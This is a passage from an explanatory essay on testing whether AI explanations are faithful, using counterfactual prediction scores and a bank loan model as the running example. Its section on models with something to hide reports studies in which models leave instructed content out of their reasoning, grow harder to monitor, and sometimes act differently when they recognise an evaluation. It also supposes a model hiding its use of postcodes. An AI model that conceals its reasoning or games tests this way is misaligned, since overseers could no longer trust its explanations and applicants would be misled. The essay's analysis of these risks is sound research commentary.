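Mayne and colleagues point out that NSG is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 90%, an NSG of 67%, but the model has a hidden rule that affects one application in a hundred. Even if the explanation changes the predictor's answer from right to wrong in every one of those cases, NSG falls only to 63%.

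It is better to count highly misleading explanations separately, as Mayne and colleagues do, but a sample can rule out only fairly common failures. If 1,000 randomly chosen explanations include no misleading ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a bank with a million applications a year, that is up to 3,000 people. This limit holds only if the sample resembles the applications the bank will receive, and a hidden rule may apply only to a kind of applicant that the sample omits.

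Training a model to raise its average score has a similar weakness, because the model can do so by improving reasoning that was already informative. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the reward, so that a model gains nothing by improving the most informative quarter of its attempts at each prompt. They tried this on GPT-OSS-120B after other training had made its reasoning shorter and less complete. On difficult science questions, training with the capped reward recovered 56% of the average drop in a language model's ratings of how complete and clear the reasoning was. It recovered 61% of the drop for the worst of four attempts at each question, though that is a much weaker test than the worst of a million. The capped reward did better than the plain average reward on both the average rating and the worst of four.

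### Models with something to hide

Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons for predicting diabetes or a high income. They say it is an important unanswered question whether the results carry over to models that do have such an incentive.

The incentive can also come from the company using the model. A bank that wanted to conceal its use of postcodes could instruct the model never to mention them. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told it was being monitored. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control.

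The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the tests in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). When researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, recent models did so more successfully than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The finding applies to models with explicit instructions, which is the relevant case for a bank with a line about postcodes in its prompt. AISI has no figures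 for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Models also have less need to write their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. This makes tests that edit the reasoning harder to interpret, since an unchanged answer may show only that the model didn't need the text. It may also weaken the reassuring result about complex hints. If models acknowledged those hints because they had to work them out in writing, a model that can work them out without writing may be less likely to mention them.

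A prediction test has the advantage that it can expose factors a model leaves out of its explanations. If a model never mentions postcodes but still uses them, its decisions will change when the postcode does, and the predictor will be wrong. To pass, the model would have to change its decisions during the test as well as its explanations. This is now plausible. Mayne and colleagues saw occasional signs that models had recognised the evaluation, and 凤凰网 reports AISI's finding that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored. The test also exposes the omission only if someone thinks to change the postcode.

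### Evidence of faithfulness, or a definition of it?

The strong claim is that being faithful means nothing more than predicting behaviour. Suzuki and Wang define complete faithfulness this way, and Mayne and colleagues come close when they describe an NSG of 1 as "perfectly faithful". The argument for the strong claim is that it replaces an obscure idea with one that people can check, and ignores only details that don't affect outcomes. For example, a loan applicant has no reason to care whether a program multiplied or divided if the decision is the same.

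Predictive value works poorly as a definition of faithfulness, at least when the score is a gain such as NSG. Mayne and colleagues found a lower NSG for the same explanations when the predictors were stronger, but an explanation can't become less faithful because its reader is better informed. The program that stops at the first failed check is another objection, because its explanation was true but still misled the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the strong claim outright because they hold that matching outputs are not enough if the algorithms differ.

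Their alternative also requires prediction. An explanation meets their standard if the values it implies for each layer of the network closely match the real ones, so it has to predict what happens inside the model as well as what comes out. The dispute is therefore partly about which quantities an explanation should predict. But a sentence like "I refused because of the late payments" doesn't imply a value for any layer, so the standard can't be applied to it until someone can translate such sentences into statements about activations.

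Lewis-Lim and colleagues make the modest claim that successful prediction is evidence of faithfulness. They accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, and measure behaviour because they can't observe the internal computation directly. Jacovi and Goldberg might object, since they warn that people's success at a task is unrelated to faithfulness. But their warning concerns people who use a model's advice to make decisions, and an explanation can help those people just by showing when the model is likely to be wrong. A false explanation is much less likely to consistently predict how the model will respond when the feature it cites changes and everything correlated with that feature stays fixed.

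The modest claim is better supported. It also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's other proposal, which is to ask how faithful explanations are, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether they are strictly faithful (a "unicorn", in their words). The bank might find that its model's explanations are reliable about payment history but poor about borderline incomes. It could then tell applicants which kind they had received.

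For a single applicant, a simpler test is to delete the late payments and run the model again. If the model approves the application, the late payments made the difference, regardless of the explanation. The bank needs an explanation for changes nobody has tried, and then it has to rely on how well similar explanations predicted the results of changes that have been tested.
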